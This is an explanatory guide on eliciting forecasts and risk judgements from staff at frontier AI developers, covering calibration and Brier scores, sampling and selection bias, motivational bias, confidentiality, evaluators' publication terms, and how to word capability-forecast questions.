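# How to interview frontier AI developers' staff for forecasts and risk judgements

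## What expert elicitation is and why AI company staff are asked

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for turning what experts know into stated quantities or probabilities, with a record of their reasons. Analysts have used it since the 1970s when a decision had to be made before the data were available. They have used it to estimate how often a large coolant pipe in a reactor will break, how many deaths fine soot causes, and how likely a volcanic event is at a nuclear waste site. More recently, researchers, outside evaluators and AI companies have begun asking similar questions of staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They want to know what future models will be able to do, how likely those models are to do serious harm, and whether the employer handles danger well.

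In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, a 2014 talk, the Carnegie Mellon risk analyst Granger Morgan defined expert elicitation as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts" about an uncertain quantity or process in their field, often as probability distributions. A probability distribution shows how likely the different possible values are, instead of giving one best guess.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) sets a stricter test, with five minimum conditions. The question must be precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking for clarification. A formal protocol must set out in writing who is asked what and how. The experts must all receive the same summary of the evidence. Someone, typically an independent interviewer, must help them turn their judgements into numbers. The result must be quantitative,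 usually a probability. EPA also reserves the term for questions of fact. Experts can judge how likely a model is to help a novice make a pathogen, but they have no special standing on whether that likelihood is acceptable, which is a question of values. A question like "is this model safe enough?" mixes the two.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) defines expert elicitation more broadly. Its 2024 *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* also allows an elicitation to end in qualitative insights about a technical issue. Some work with AI staff counts as elicitation only under this broader definition. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each, then sorted the transcripts by the positions people took. Their main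 results are counts of people who hold a view. By the EPA list this is an interview study, and a count of 17 out of 25 doesn't show how confident any of the 17 were.

### Polls and journalism

An opinion poll measures what a population thinks. If 40% of a company's staff believe that the next model will be dangerous, a poll that finds 40% is accurate whether or not the model turns out to be dangerous. An elicitation uses the staff's judgements to learn about the model itself, which changes who should be in the sample. Morgan looks for experts who together cover all the major perspectives in the field, including the unpopular ones, rather than a statistically representative group. The experts don't have to agree. The National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017) distinguishes elicitation, where each expert reports an individual probability distribution, from committees that reach a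 consensus through discussion.

A journalist may interview the same people, but looks for what is new, changes the questions from one source to the next and prints the answers that matter to the story. An elicitor asks everyone the same core questions, presses for a number and the evidence against it, and reports all the answers. Journalists are better at checking what they are told. They get hold of documents and find a second source, which matters a good deal when interviewees are talking about their own employer.

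### Subjective probability, calibration and the Brier score

When a researcher gives a 30% chance that AI will run a whole research project unaided by the end of 2028, the number is a subjective probability. It expresses how strongly that person believes this will happen, given everything they know. It can't be a frequency, because the period can't be repeated. *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions* (Staël von Holstein and Matheson, 1978) calls probability "an encoding of information". Two people with different information can therefore give different probabilities for the same event without either being mistaken, and the reason for asking insiders is that their information differs from other people's.

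Morgan points out that even subjective judgements must obey the laws of probability. An expert who gives an event a 30% chance of happening by 2028, for example, cannot give it a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Where there is plenty of evidence on identical repeated events, the judgements should also converge on the observed frequency. Experts need to give these judgements as numbers because people interpret words like "likely" differently. When members of a committee of EPA's science advisers put numbers to "likely", the lowest probability they would attach to it varied by four orders of magnitude.

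Calibration is how closely an expert's stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events an expert gives a 70% chance should occur. The same applies to ranges. If an expert gives the true value a 10% chance of being below each range and a 10% chance of being above it, about 20% of the true values should fall outside the ranges, as the National Academies explain. For many experts the share is higher, because they make their ranges too narrow.

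Take two experts who judge the same five events, of which three happen. One said 90% every time, the other 60%. Three in five is 60%, so the second expert is perfectly calibrated and the first is overconfident. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, puts a number on the difference. In its common form for yes-or-no events it is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

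Brier score = (1/N) × Σ(p − o)²

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The expert who said 90% has three gaps of 0.1 and two of 0.9, so the score is (3 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) / 5 = 0.33. The expert who said 60% scores (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36) / 5 = 0.24. Someone who knows nothing and says 50% for every event scores 0.25, which is better than the confident expert and only slightly worse than the calibrated one. A third expert who gave 90% to the three events that happened and 10% to the other two would score 0.01. An expert can be well calibrated while knowing very little, so a decision-maker wants someone who can also tell which events are likely to happen and which are not.

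Five events are too few to judge an expert by, though. Even if an expert's 90% statements come true nine times in ten, independently of each other, three or fewer out of five will happen about 8% of the time.

The Brier score also gives an expert a reason to be honest. Someone who believes *p* but says *q* has an expected score of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on what the expert says, and it is smallest when *q* equals *p*. This works on company staff only if somebody scores their forecasts afterwards and they care more about the score than about how their answers make their employer look.

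### Where the method came from

EPA traces expert elicitation to the decision theory of the early 1950s. Consultants at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) developed the interview while helping clients make large decisions under uncertainty. *Probability Encoding in Decision Analysis* (Spetzler and Staël von Holstein, 1975) sets out the group's philosophy and practice. The SRI interview has five stages: motivating (explain the task and find out what the expert stands to gain or lose by the answer), structuring (define the quantity), conditioning (bring out the evidence and try to prevent habitual errors), encoding (get the numbers) and verifying (check that the expert believes them).

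The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky advised the group, and much of the 1978 SRI manual's material on bias rests on their work. The manual defines bias more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a discrepancy between an expert's answers and an accurate description of what the expert knows. Even a flawless interview can therefore accurately record a belief that is wrong.

Nuclear regulators adopted expert elicitation early because the accidents they worried about had hardly ever happened. Critics of earlier studies had asked for principles on how to collect and use expert opinion. In response, analysts developed a method for NUREG-1150, a landmark study of severe reactor accidents. The method called for choosing experts with diverse opinions and using the best available techniques for eliciting probabilities, including debiasing (Hora and Iman, 1989). The NRC's list of later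 uses includes estimating earthquake hazards for reactor sites, rates of coolant loss and the chance that a human operator will make an error.

Elicitation had a rougher start in environmental regulation. EPA staff first tried to get probabilities from health experts for the 1977–78 review of the ozone standard. The staff had little experience and no formal protocol, and much of the scientific community was sceptical. For lead, between 1983 and 1986, they first developed and piloted a protocol, and outside reviewers judged the results favourably. In a later elicitation on fine particles and early death, twelve experts each gave a distribution for the effect. Applied to one new air-quality standard, their central estimates ranged from about 1,200 to about 12,700 early deaths avoided in 2020. The experts were leaders in one field and had the same studies in front of them, yet their estimates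 differed tenfold, which an average would have hidden.

The American Bar Association told the US government in 2003 that elicited distributions risk a "false sense of precision" where the science is too uncertain, and that agencies should use them sparingly. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a review in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, concludes that elicitation can be a valuable addition to other evidence, but only on topics where somebody has knowledge that supports prediction. In the talk based on the review, Morgan warns against using it as a cheap alternative to doing the science, and is most doubtful about predictive expertise where the behaviour of individuals and societies decides the outcome. That doubt applies more to forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe, which depends heavily on what companies,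 governments and criminals do, than to forecasts of how well a model will do on a given task next year, which is largely a technical matter.

### What insiders have that outsiders lack

According to the National Academies, elicitation does not add new information the way an experiment or a measurement would. This is a limitation for questions about reactor pipes or soot, because the experts have mostly read the same literature as everyone else. But AI company staff know some things that have never been shared outside their companies, so interviewing them can give the public new information even though it adds nothing to what is known inside.

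Staff are asked partly because they know about models that the company has not released. A developer uses and tests a model before the public sees it, and may never release the strongest version. Field and colleagues report that 17 of their 25 interviewees expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use. Twenty gave a clear answer on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Half of them expected these models to stay internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend. The most common reason given for secrecy was competitive advantage, which came up in 12 interviews, followed by scarce computing power in 10. One researcher reckoned that $100,000 of computing might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, which leaves little reason to sell it to customers. Participants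 in 10 interviews mentioned the need to show investors revenue as a reason to release models. One participant who thought internal-only use might well happen called it a big risk factor because "there's just less information". If models do stay internal, staff will be one of the few remaining sources of information about them.

AI company staff are also asked because they can see data that outsiders can't. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that public benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, are a poor guide to how far AI has taken over AI research. Most cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing which ideas to pursue. They also don't capture the difficulty of fitting a tool into a real job. Nobody outside can see whether safety teams gain as much from AI as other teams do, or how often AI errors slip past human review. Chan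 and colleagues propose 14 metrics to fill these gaps and count staff surveys among the easiest to start with, though they want the metrics read together because each has weaknesses. They accept that some of the data may be too commercially sensitive to share beyond auditors and key officials.

Staff judgement is also useful when tests stop being informative. A developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability if it fails a task easier than the dangerous one. Once the model passes, the developer can no longer make that argument, but the pass doesn't prove that the model has the dangerous ability. For example, a model may solve every self-contained coding problem and still be unable to carry out a research project for months. Anthropic surveyed its own staff after its tests had reached this point. People who work with a model every day have at least seen it succeed and fail on real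 work.

### Forecasts, risks and reports on the employer

Interviewers ask insiders for things that differ in kind, and a method that suits one can ruin another.

Capability forecasts are the closest to classical elicitation. A question such as "Will a model do this task, under these conditions, by this date?" is settled within months or years, so interviewers can score the people who gave probabilities. Most of the effort goes into wording the questions. The sample can be small and hand-picked, because one researcher who has seen the relevant results may be more informative than fifty who have not.

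Probabilities of harm look like other forecasts, but the largest harms don't happen repeatedly, so there is no series of outcomes to check a person's estimates against. Someone who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe this century will never have a Brier score for it. The interviewer has to rely on indirect evidence: whether the number agrees with the person's other answers, whether it stays roughly the same when broken into steps, and how well the person does on questions that do resolve.

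Staff who describe how their organisation behaves are giving testimony. They can report whether managers overrule safety staff, or whether people feel able to object to a launch, without estimating a probability. The advice against representative samples is reversed for these questions. Teams in one company can have very different experiences, so it matters how common each experience is, and a hand-picked panel cannot show that. A confidential staff survey is the better method, with follow-up interviews and documents to check the answers.

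Field and colleagues covered all of this in one conversation, with sections on how AI might automate AI research, on organisations and their deployment decisions, and on risks and governance. This format is good for finding out which arguments people use, but weaker for getting any of the three kinds of answer. For instance, 20 of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, which shows how they ranked the risk but not how probable they thought the harm was. Only seven of the 25 were working at a frontier developer at the time, and four more had previously worked at one.

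### Witness and forecaster

An AI company employee can report what is happening now and forecast what will happen later, and it is easy to trust the forecast too much because the employee has direct knowledge of the present. A researcher who says that a model wrote most of last month's training code is reporting an observation, which an interviewer can check by asking how they know, asking a colleague on another team, and asking for the logs. None of those checks applies when the same researcher says that models will replace the team within two years. Knowing a field doesn't guarantee skill at predicting it, so the useful questions about a forecast cover the researcher's reasoning, base rates and past accuracy.

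Insiders have an advantage as forecasters, but it probably shrinks the further ahead they look. Someone who has watched an unreleased model at work knows a good deal about what the public will be using in six months. They know little more about 2035 than a well-read outsider does, and they may be more attached to one answer. Many questions don't make clear whether they call for an observation or a forecast. For example, "Could this model do the job of a junior researcher?" sounds like a request for an observation, but unless someone has tried it, the answer is a prediction.

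In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies about AI setting off explosive growth in its own abilities. The company researchers may have seen results that the academics had not, or people who expect explosive growth may be more likely to take jobs at these companies and hear the idea more often once there. Interviewers can't tell these explanations apart by tallying forecasts, but they could begin to by asking each company researcher what they have personally seen a model do that would surprise an outsider.

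## Choosing whom to ask, and on what terms

Employees see models do different things depending on their jobs. Researchers who train models see the newest results. Product engineers use AI all day but may know little about the next model. Safety staff run the tests for dangerous abilities, and managers see how much a whole team gets done. Interviewers who want forecasts of future models need to talk to plenty of people who train them, while those studying how a company treats safety objections need people from every team, including some who have never raised an objection.

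### Informed staff, managers or a random sample

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their developers, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about what AI added to their work. It advises AI companies that run similar surveys to ask managers or productivity researchers before individual engineers. METR thinks managers and researchers might give more grounded answers because they are closer to decisions about whether spending on AI pays off. It hasn't tested this, and a manager who approved a large AI budget has a reason to believe the money was well spent.

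*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), a blog post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, discusses an Anthropic staff survey. It gives most weight to the views of employees who understand exactly what the question means and are interested in AI forecasting, and treats getting an unbiased sample as much less important.

Standard survey practice is to draw names at random from the staff list, so the researcher's contacts and the employees' enthusiasm don't affect who is invited. If most of those invited reply, the researcher can also calculate how far the sample's answer is likely to be from the whole staff's.

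These recommendations conflict mostly because they serve different purposes. A random sample shows how common an experience is among staff. It is less useful for estimating a fact about the world, such as how much research has sped up, because even a large sample will reproduce a mistake that most staff share.

Redwood's preference makes sense if people who have thought hard about a question answer it more accurately, but the evidence for that is thin. In METR's survey, METR's own employees reported smaller gains from AI than any other group. METR weakly favours the explanation that they knew about its earlier finding that developers overestimate such gains, but lists over-correction as another possible explanation. Selecting people interested in AI forecasting may also bias the panel, since people who expect fast progress are probably more likely to take it up. Judging which employees count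 as thoughtful can also easily produce a panel that agrees with the organiser.

A large company can ask both a random sample of its staff and a panel of staff chosen for their knowledge. It should finalize the panel before seeing any answers and report the two groups' results separately.

### How many people

An interview study can be small if it only has to find out which views exist. If a share *p* of researchers hold a view, the chance that at least one of *n* randomly chosen interviewees holds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If one researcher in ten holds the view, that chance is 41% with five interviews, 57% with eight and 93% with 25.

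Three studies have asked researchers how AI might automate AI research. Leibowich and colleagues gave five researchers a hypothetical scenario of full automation and asked where the bottlenecks would be. In 2024, Owen, at the research group Epoch AI, interviewed eight about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI would be able to do them. Field and colleagues, who describe both earlier studies as forerunners, interviewed 25 in August and September 2025.

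Measuring how common a view is takes many more people. Of the 25 people interviewed, 17 expected more internal-only models. Even if they had been a random sample from a large population, the share of that population who held this view could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 83%.

Interviewing several people from the same team adds less information than interviewing as many people with independent views. Participants told Field and colleagues that people with the same affiliation tended to think alike. For estimating an average, *n* people whose views have a pairwise correlation of ρ are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.5, ten teammates are worth fewer than two independent people. An interviewer with time for ten conversations should spread them over several teams and, if possible, several companies.

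### Recruitment: 182 invitations, 25 interviews

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 14% agreed. They found participants in three ways:

- Seven came from the literature. The team searched Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", then wrote to authors who had built tools for AI-assisted research or had argued for or against an intelligence explosion.
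- Eight came from workshops at two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, on topics such as self-improving models and AI agents for science.
- Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations. The team asked participants to suggest people who had thought deeply about the subject, had a different angle or disagreed with them.

This is a sensible way to collect arguments. Asking for people who disagree partly offsets the tendency of people to recommend their friends, which is the main weakness of recommendations. But all three routes favour people who already find the subject interesting. Many of the personal contacts came through ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 rank automated AI research among the most urgent AI risks, and some of that agreement may come from how they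 were recruited.

Only 11 of the study's 25 participants are also current or former staff of frontier developers, fewer than its subject suggests. The others are nine academics (five of them PhD students), three people from other companies and two from nonprofits. The 11 insiders all appear in the study as research scientists, so it provides little evidence of what engineers, security staff or executives think.

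A low response rate distorts results most when willingness to be interviewed is correlated with the opinion being studied. Suppose 30% of the people invited believe that AI will soon automate AI research, and that believers are three times as likely to accept. Believers will then make up 56% of the interviewees, and inviting ten times as many people would not change that share.

METR had the same difficulty on a larger scale. About 2% of the people it emailed completed its survey, compared with a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts. METR acknowledges that its results plausibly suffer from significant selection bias. It paid about 70% of participants, an average of $200 each. Payment gets busy people to take part, but will do little to persuade a well-paid AI researcher who fears trouble at work.

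In 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a set of insider videos as frominside.ai. These are even further from a random sample, and Palisade says they aren't representative. Few employees will agree to appear in a public video about their own industry, and those who do probably have something they want the public to hear. Viewers can follow an argument at length and judge the person making it, but they can't tell from the videos how many colleagues agree.

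### Why company researchers and academics disagree

Field and colleagues found that most current company researchers saw a clear path to automated AI research through incremental improvement. The academics' views varied more, and several saw obstacles that would require a conceptual breakthrough. The four former company researchers had mixed views. All the company participants reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, encouraged by management, while many academics had given it little thought.

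One explanation is that company staff are closer to the evidence. A former company researcher cited first-hand experience of rapid progress and of seeing sceptics' arguments turn out false. If that is right, company researchers should also forecast better, and events so far have been more consistent with their views. A year after the interviews, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. But this faster progress is not yet an explosion, and company researchers could have been right without having better evidence.

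Self-selection would produce the same gap between company staff and academics. Company participants said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier developers. Their answers would then differ from academics' on their first day at work, which counts against the first explanation. An interviewer can test this by asking when each person formed their view and reading what they wrote before they joined. Comparing recent joiners with applicants who turned down an offer would be a better test, but only the companies know who those applicants are.

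The more sceptical participants suspected commercial incentives, since companies that depend on investors gain by exaggerating what their technology will do. This explains public statements better than it explains anonymous interviews, which investors don't hear. Incentives could still influence those interviews, because someone who has spent years in a place where doubt is unwelcome may sincerely stop doubting. If the same employees were much more bullish in public than in confidence, deliberate exaggeration would be the more likely cause.

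Academics have their own incentives, so their answers aren't a neutral baseline. One PhD student said people who raise such scenarios in academia risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought academics avoided the subject for fear of losing funding. The divide may also be partly geographical. Participants familiar with China or Europe described widespread scepticism there, and one said Chinese AI companies mostly wanted to sell applications. The study counts only xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as frontier companies, so it can't separate the effect of working at a frontier company from the effect of being in Silicon Valley.

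The interviews included seven people on one side and nine on the other, which is too few to determine how much each explanation contributes. Self-selection is the hardest to dismiss because the people it would embarrass raised it themselves.

### What insiders stand to gain or lose

Motivational bias is distortion caused by what the expert or their employer stands to gain or lose from the answer. Many AI company employees own shares or options, which gain value when investors expect rapid progress and may lose value when the public expects a disaster. The timing of an interview can make this bias worse. For example, Anthropic was preparing for its stock market debut when METR interviewed its staff in 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

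Loyalty can also affect what staff say, since few people like to tell a stranger that their friends are careless. Bold forecasts also help a company raise money and hire researchers who want to work where the important work happens. One startup founder in the Field study thought that the leading companies had to find another $20 billion every year.

Worry about the technology can also bias answers. Someone who took the job to make AI safer may give a high probability of catastrophe, or an early date for dangerous models, in the hope that governments will act. Staff who own shares may also lean towards early dates, in which case averaging the two groups' answers won't cancel the error.

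An answer that goes against a person's interest deserves more weight. Suppose an employee is equally likely to believe that a model is dangerous or safe. If they believe it is dangerous, there is a 60% chance they will say so. If they believe it is safe, there is a 5% chance they will call it dangerous. When this person says "dangerous", there is a 92% chance that they believe it (0.60 / 0.65), but when they say "safe", the chance is only 70% (0.95 / 1.35). For a campaigner inside the company, "safe" would be the answer that deserves more weight, so the interviewer needs to know each person's interests. It helps to ask everyone about their shareholding, reasons for joining and public positions, and to store those answers separately from the rest.

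### Who runs the study

A company has far better access to its own staff than outsiders do. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers, held 53 detailed interviews and examined records of how staff used its coding tool. By contrast, Field and colleagues sent 182 invitations and reached seven current employees across all frontier developers.

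But staff who answer their employer's questions know that their employer will read the answers. In a later Anthropic survey on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of ability, the company followed up with employees whose answers implied higher risk. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) warns that people may feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than in a survey. METR had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

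Redwood Research would prefer a third party to run staff surveys and standardise them across companies. An outsider working with a company's permission can get extensive access to its staff. For the autumn assessment, METR held about 15 interviews with key staff, according to process notes that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It also met frequently with the two employees it considered the company's best informed on measuring the acceleration, who gathered data, carried out analysis and commented on the work. Their help probably made the assessment much better informed, but it also made METR depend on employees of the company it was assessing.

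Outside evaluators have interests too. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units they bill by. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, which gives evaluators a reason to stay on good terms with them. Independent academics have less to lose by upsetting the companies, but they hear only from employees willing to talk without company permission.

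### What to promise respondents

Field and colleagues began each interview by reading out a consent script, and started recording early in the script to have proof of consent. They told participants that they could skip any question and were speaking for themselves, not for any organisation. The team would transcribe the recording within 48 hours, remove names and generalise any details that might identify someone. It would delete the recording unless asked to keep it, and delete the transcripts when the research ended. It would present results in aggregate, perhaps with some quotations under a participant number and a general description of the person's job. Participants then had to agree to these terms by saying "I confirm".

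Participants could change their answers or withdraw during the same 48 hours, until the team had anonymised the transcript. This is a short period for company staff, who may only realise that a remark was risky when the company announces something the following month. The team also let participants review their quotes before publication, which requires a record of who said each one. A study that keeps such a record could let participants withdraw until they have approved their quotes.

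Anonymity doesn't free employees from the confidentiality agreements they normally sign, which tend to cover unreleased models and training methods. The script has no reminder about employers' secrets, and it would be wise to add one because a forecast alone can reveal a secret. Suppose an employee who has watched an unreleased model pass a test is asked, "Will a model pass this test by December?" An honest answer of 99% would give the secret away, so they may skip the question. If the best-informed people skip it, the average leaves out their forecasts, so a report should state how many people skipped each question.

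A company can solve part of this by authorising its staff to talk. METR's interviews at Anthropic covered a wide range of topics agreed in advance, excluding particularly sensitive ones. Employees then know what they may discuss, but the company has decided which topics to exclude.

Removing names is rarely enough to protect people's identities in a small field. Suppose a company has six people working on automated research, and a report quotes "a researcher who works on automation". Colleagues already know it was one of those six, and a remark about a previous job may tell them which one. If the report shows that all six said their manager ignores safety concerns, the manager knows what each of them said. A common precaution is to publish no figures for groups smaller than five or ten, and to check that readers can't work out the missing figures by subtracting one published total from another.

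The Field study shows how easily a report can weaken its participants' anonymity. It generalises job titles to descriptions such as "Research Scientist" and "PhD Student", but puts a participant number on most quotations. A reader can collect one person's numbered quotations and combine the clues, and an appendix gives one participant's university beside their number. The team also recorded the calls on Google Meet, although participants included researchers from Google DeepMind. Interviewers of company staff should avoid services that the employer runs, regardless of the privacy policy.

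Employees who fear retaliation will want to know exactly who can see the raw answers. "Your answers are confidential" is too vague. Interviewers should name the people with access, and say when they will destroy the recordings and whether the employer will learn who took part.

### Who can veto the text

Field and colleagues let participants check quotes but gave no company a say over the paper. Evaluators who work inside a company usually have to give it some control over what they publish. The terms METR accepted from Anthropic were quite different for two of its 2026 assessments.

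METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in the spring under a mutual nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the review. It did neither, and METR published its judgement that the evidence in the report was inadequate to support the conclusion. METR could say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had appeared. But an unused veto can still influence a review, because the writers know about it while they write. METR said it wanted future company review to cover redactions only.

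In the autumn assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and it shared its highest-level conclusions about risk freely.

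The redactions limited readers more than the veto did, although the veto sounds harsher. Readers of the spring review could follow METR's reasoning and disagree with it, while readers of the autumn assessment have to take much of it on trust. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR. Both reasons may be sincere, but an outsider can't tell which one explains a given cut.

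A company doesn't have to be given approval over the whole text. The companies in the pilot that produced METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, but warned that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The companies have sometimes promised more in public than in their contracts. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over full reports. The parties also discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work, to protect trade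 secrets. If a colleague sat in on an interview, the respondent's answers would be worth very little on any subject the employer finds uncomfortable.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) describes a separate arrangement for which METR had better terms by mid-October. Six METR employees got Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need the company's approval to publish. METR has also proposed that all developers allow private interviews with staff.

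Under OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research, Apollo can't publish information based on discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes the clause in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects readers from office gossip and suits claims that logs or documents can confirm. It works badly for an employee's forecast, or for their account of a manager dismissing a warning, because the conversation may be the only evidence.

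## Wording questions about future AI capabilities

Two researchers who agree completely about where AI is heading can still give dates decades apart if they understand the question differently. The clairvoyant test, one of EPA's minimum conditions for an elicitation, catches much of this ambiguity before the interviews begin. A question passes if someone who knew the future could answer it without asking what you meant. The SRI analysts' example of a failure was "the price of wheat" in a given year, because the clairvoyant would still have to ask what kind of wheat, how much of it, on which day, at which exchange, and whether you meant the buying or the selling price.

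Questions about AI often fail because respondents interpret the terms differently. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 3.9% thought it impossible. Disagreement about whether AGI already exists is not a difference in forecasts. Some respondents may know more than others about current models, but most of them probably read "wide range" and "well-trained" differently. An interviewer can easily check for this problem in advance by asking a few colleagues whether the event has already occurred, and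 rewriting the question if they disagree.

### Rewriting "When will AI replace researchers?"

Several words in the question "When will AI replace researchers?" are ambiguous. "Replace", for example, could mean that AI can do the work, or that companies have stopped paying people to do it. An interviewer interested in ability could instead ask, "When will AI be able to do researchers' work?"

In a question about future capabilities, "AI" could mean a public chatbot, an unreleased model or a thousand copies of one working together, perhaps with human help. Insiders are useful for what they know about unreleased systems, so a better wording is "your company's best AI system, released or not, working without human help".

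"Researchers' work" covers everything from choosing a direction for the next five years to fixing a chart. A task that is usable in a forecasting question has a beginning and an end, such as taking a machine learning question that one of the company's researchers spent a month on and writing a paper that answers it.

The question also needs a standard of quality, because a bad paper is easy to produce. The standard could be "as good as the paper the company's researcher wrote", as long as somebody compares the two papers. "Human level" is too vague, because humans vary in ability.

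If a question sets no cost limit, the answer might depend on a single run that costs more than a researcher earns in a year. A limit near the cost of employing a researcher for a month, say $50,000, keeps the question focused on whether AI could replace people.

"When" needs a date close enough for someone to check the answer. The company has a stake in the result, so the judges should come from outside it. The finished question might be:

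> In December 2028 your company gives its best AI system, released or not, 20 machine learning questions it has not seen before. Each took one of the company's researchers about a month to answer. The system works without human help and may use up to $50,000 of computing per question. Three outside researchers compare the system's paper on each question with the researcher's, without knowing which is which. What is the probability that, on at least 10 of the 20 questions, at least two of the three judge the system's paper as good as the researcher's or better?

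A clairvoyant could answer this question, as long as the test takes place. The interviewer needs a rule, agreed in advance, for what happens to the question if the company never runs the test. Cancelling the question is simplest, but companies are probably keener to run tests they expect their models to pass, so the remaining forecasts won't be a representative sample.

The question should ask how likely a majority of the judges is to say yes, not what share of them will. Someone who is sure that 40% of a large panel will say yes would answer "40%" to a question about shares, but would see almost no chance of a majority saying yes.

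A more precise question is also narrower. An AI system could pass this test while the company still needed people to choose research questions, which matters to a developer that surveys its staff about "drop-in" replacements for researchers. The interviewer can ask for the numerical forecast first, and then ask what the team would still need people for if a system passed the test.

Before running the experiments in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), the team asked 12 of the paper's coauthors how likely an AI agent was to reach the highest bar of success. To reach it, the agent had to produce a paper that the original researchers, as reviewers, would give at least a set grade. The respondents knew the details of the software around the model but not the research questions. Two said 10% or less, five said 20–30%, four said 40–60% and one said 95%. Because the team specified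 the judges and the standard, most of that spread is probably real disagreement about what agents can do. The team also asked what would cause a failure. Seven of the 12 named creativity and judgement, and only one named execution. The team can check these predictions as well as whether the agent succeeded.

A follow-up about "moderate" success was less clear, because respondents could reasonably wonder whether complete success also counted. It described an agent that answers the question well, or impresses the reviewer, but doesn't turn the work into an acceptable finished product. The person who gave 95% for the highest bar would have to say at least 95% if complete success counted and at most 5% if it didn't. Asking about "at least moderate" success would have removed the ambiguity.

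### A fixed year or a fixed probability

An interviewer can fix the year and ask for a probability ("How likely is this by 2030?") or fix the probability and ask for a year ("By what year is this 50% likely?"). Most people's answers to the two versions don't match, although a person with settled beliefs would give matching answers.

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive. It surveyed published AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes that year's questions as almost identical to the earlier ones, so the rounds are comparable. The organisers also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of a question, so a large difference between the groups' answers must come from the wording.

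Asking when AI will reach a capability tends to produce earlier forecasts than asking how likely it is to do so by a given date. In a 2016 survey, some respondents were asked when "high-level machine intelligence", roughly AI that beats people at everything, would be 50% likely. Their median answer was 40 years. Others were asked how likely it was within 40 years, and their median was 30%. If the wording had made no difference, the second median would have been 50%, because anyone who puts the 50% point within 40 years must also give it at least a 50% chance in that time. Most of the questions about particular tasks and jobs showed the same pattern.

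It isn't clear which wording better reflects what people believe. Asking for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening may suggest that it is bound to become likely eventually. Asking for the probability that it happens by a fixed year may invite a cautious, low number. An interviewer with time can ask both questions, some minutes apart, and point out any mismatch, because the respondent's explanation is often more informative than either answer.

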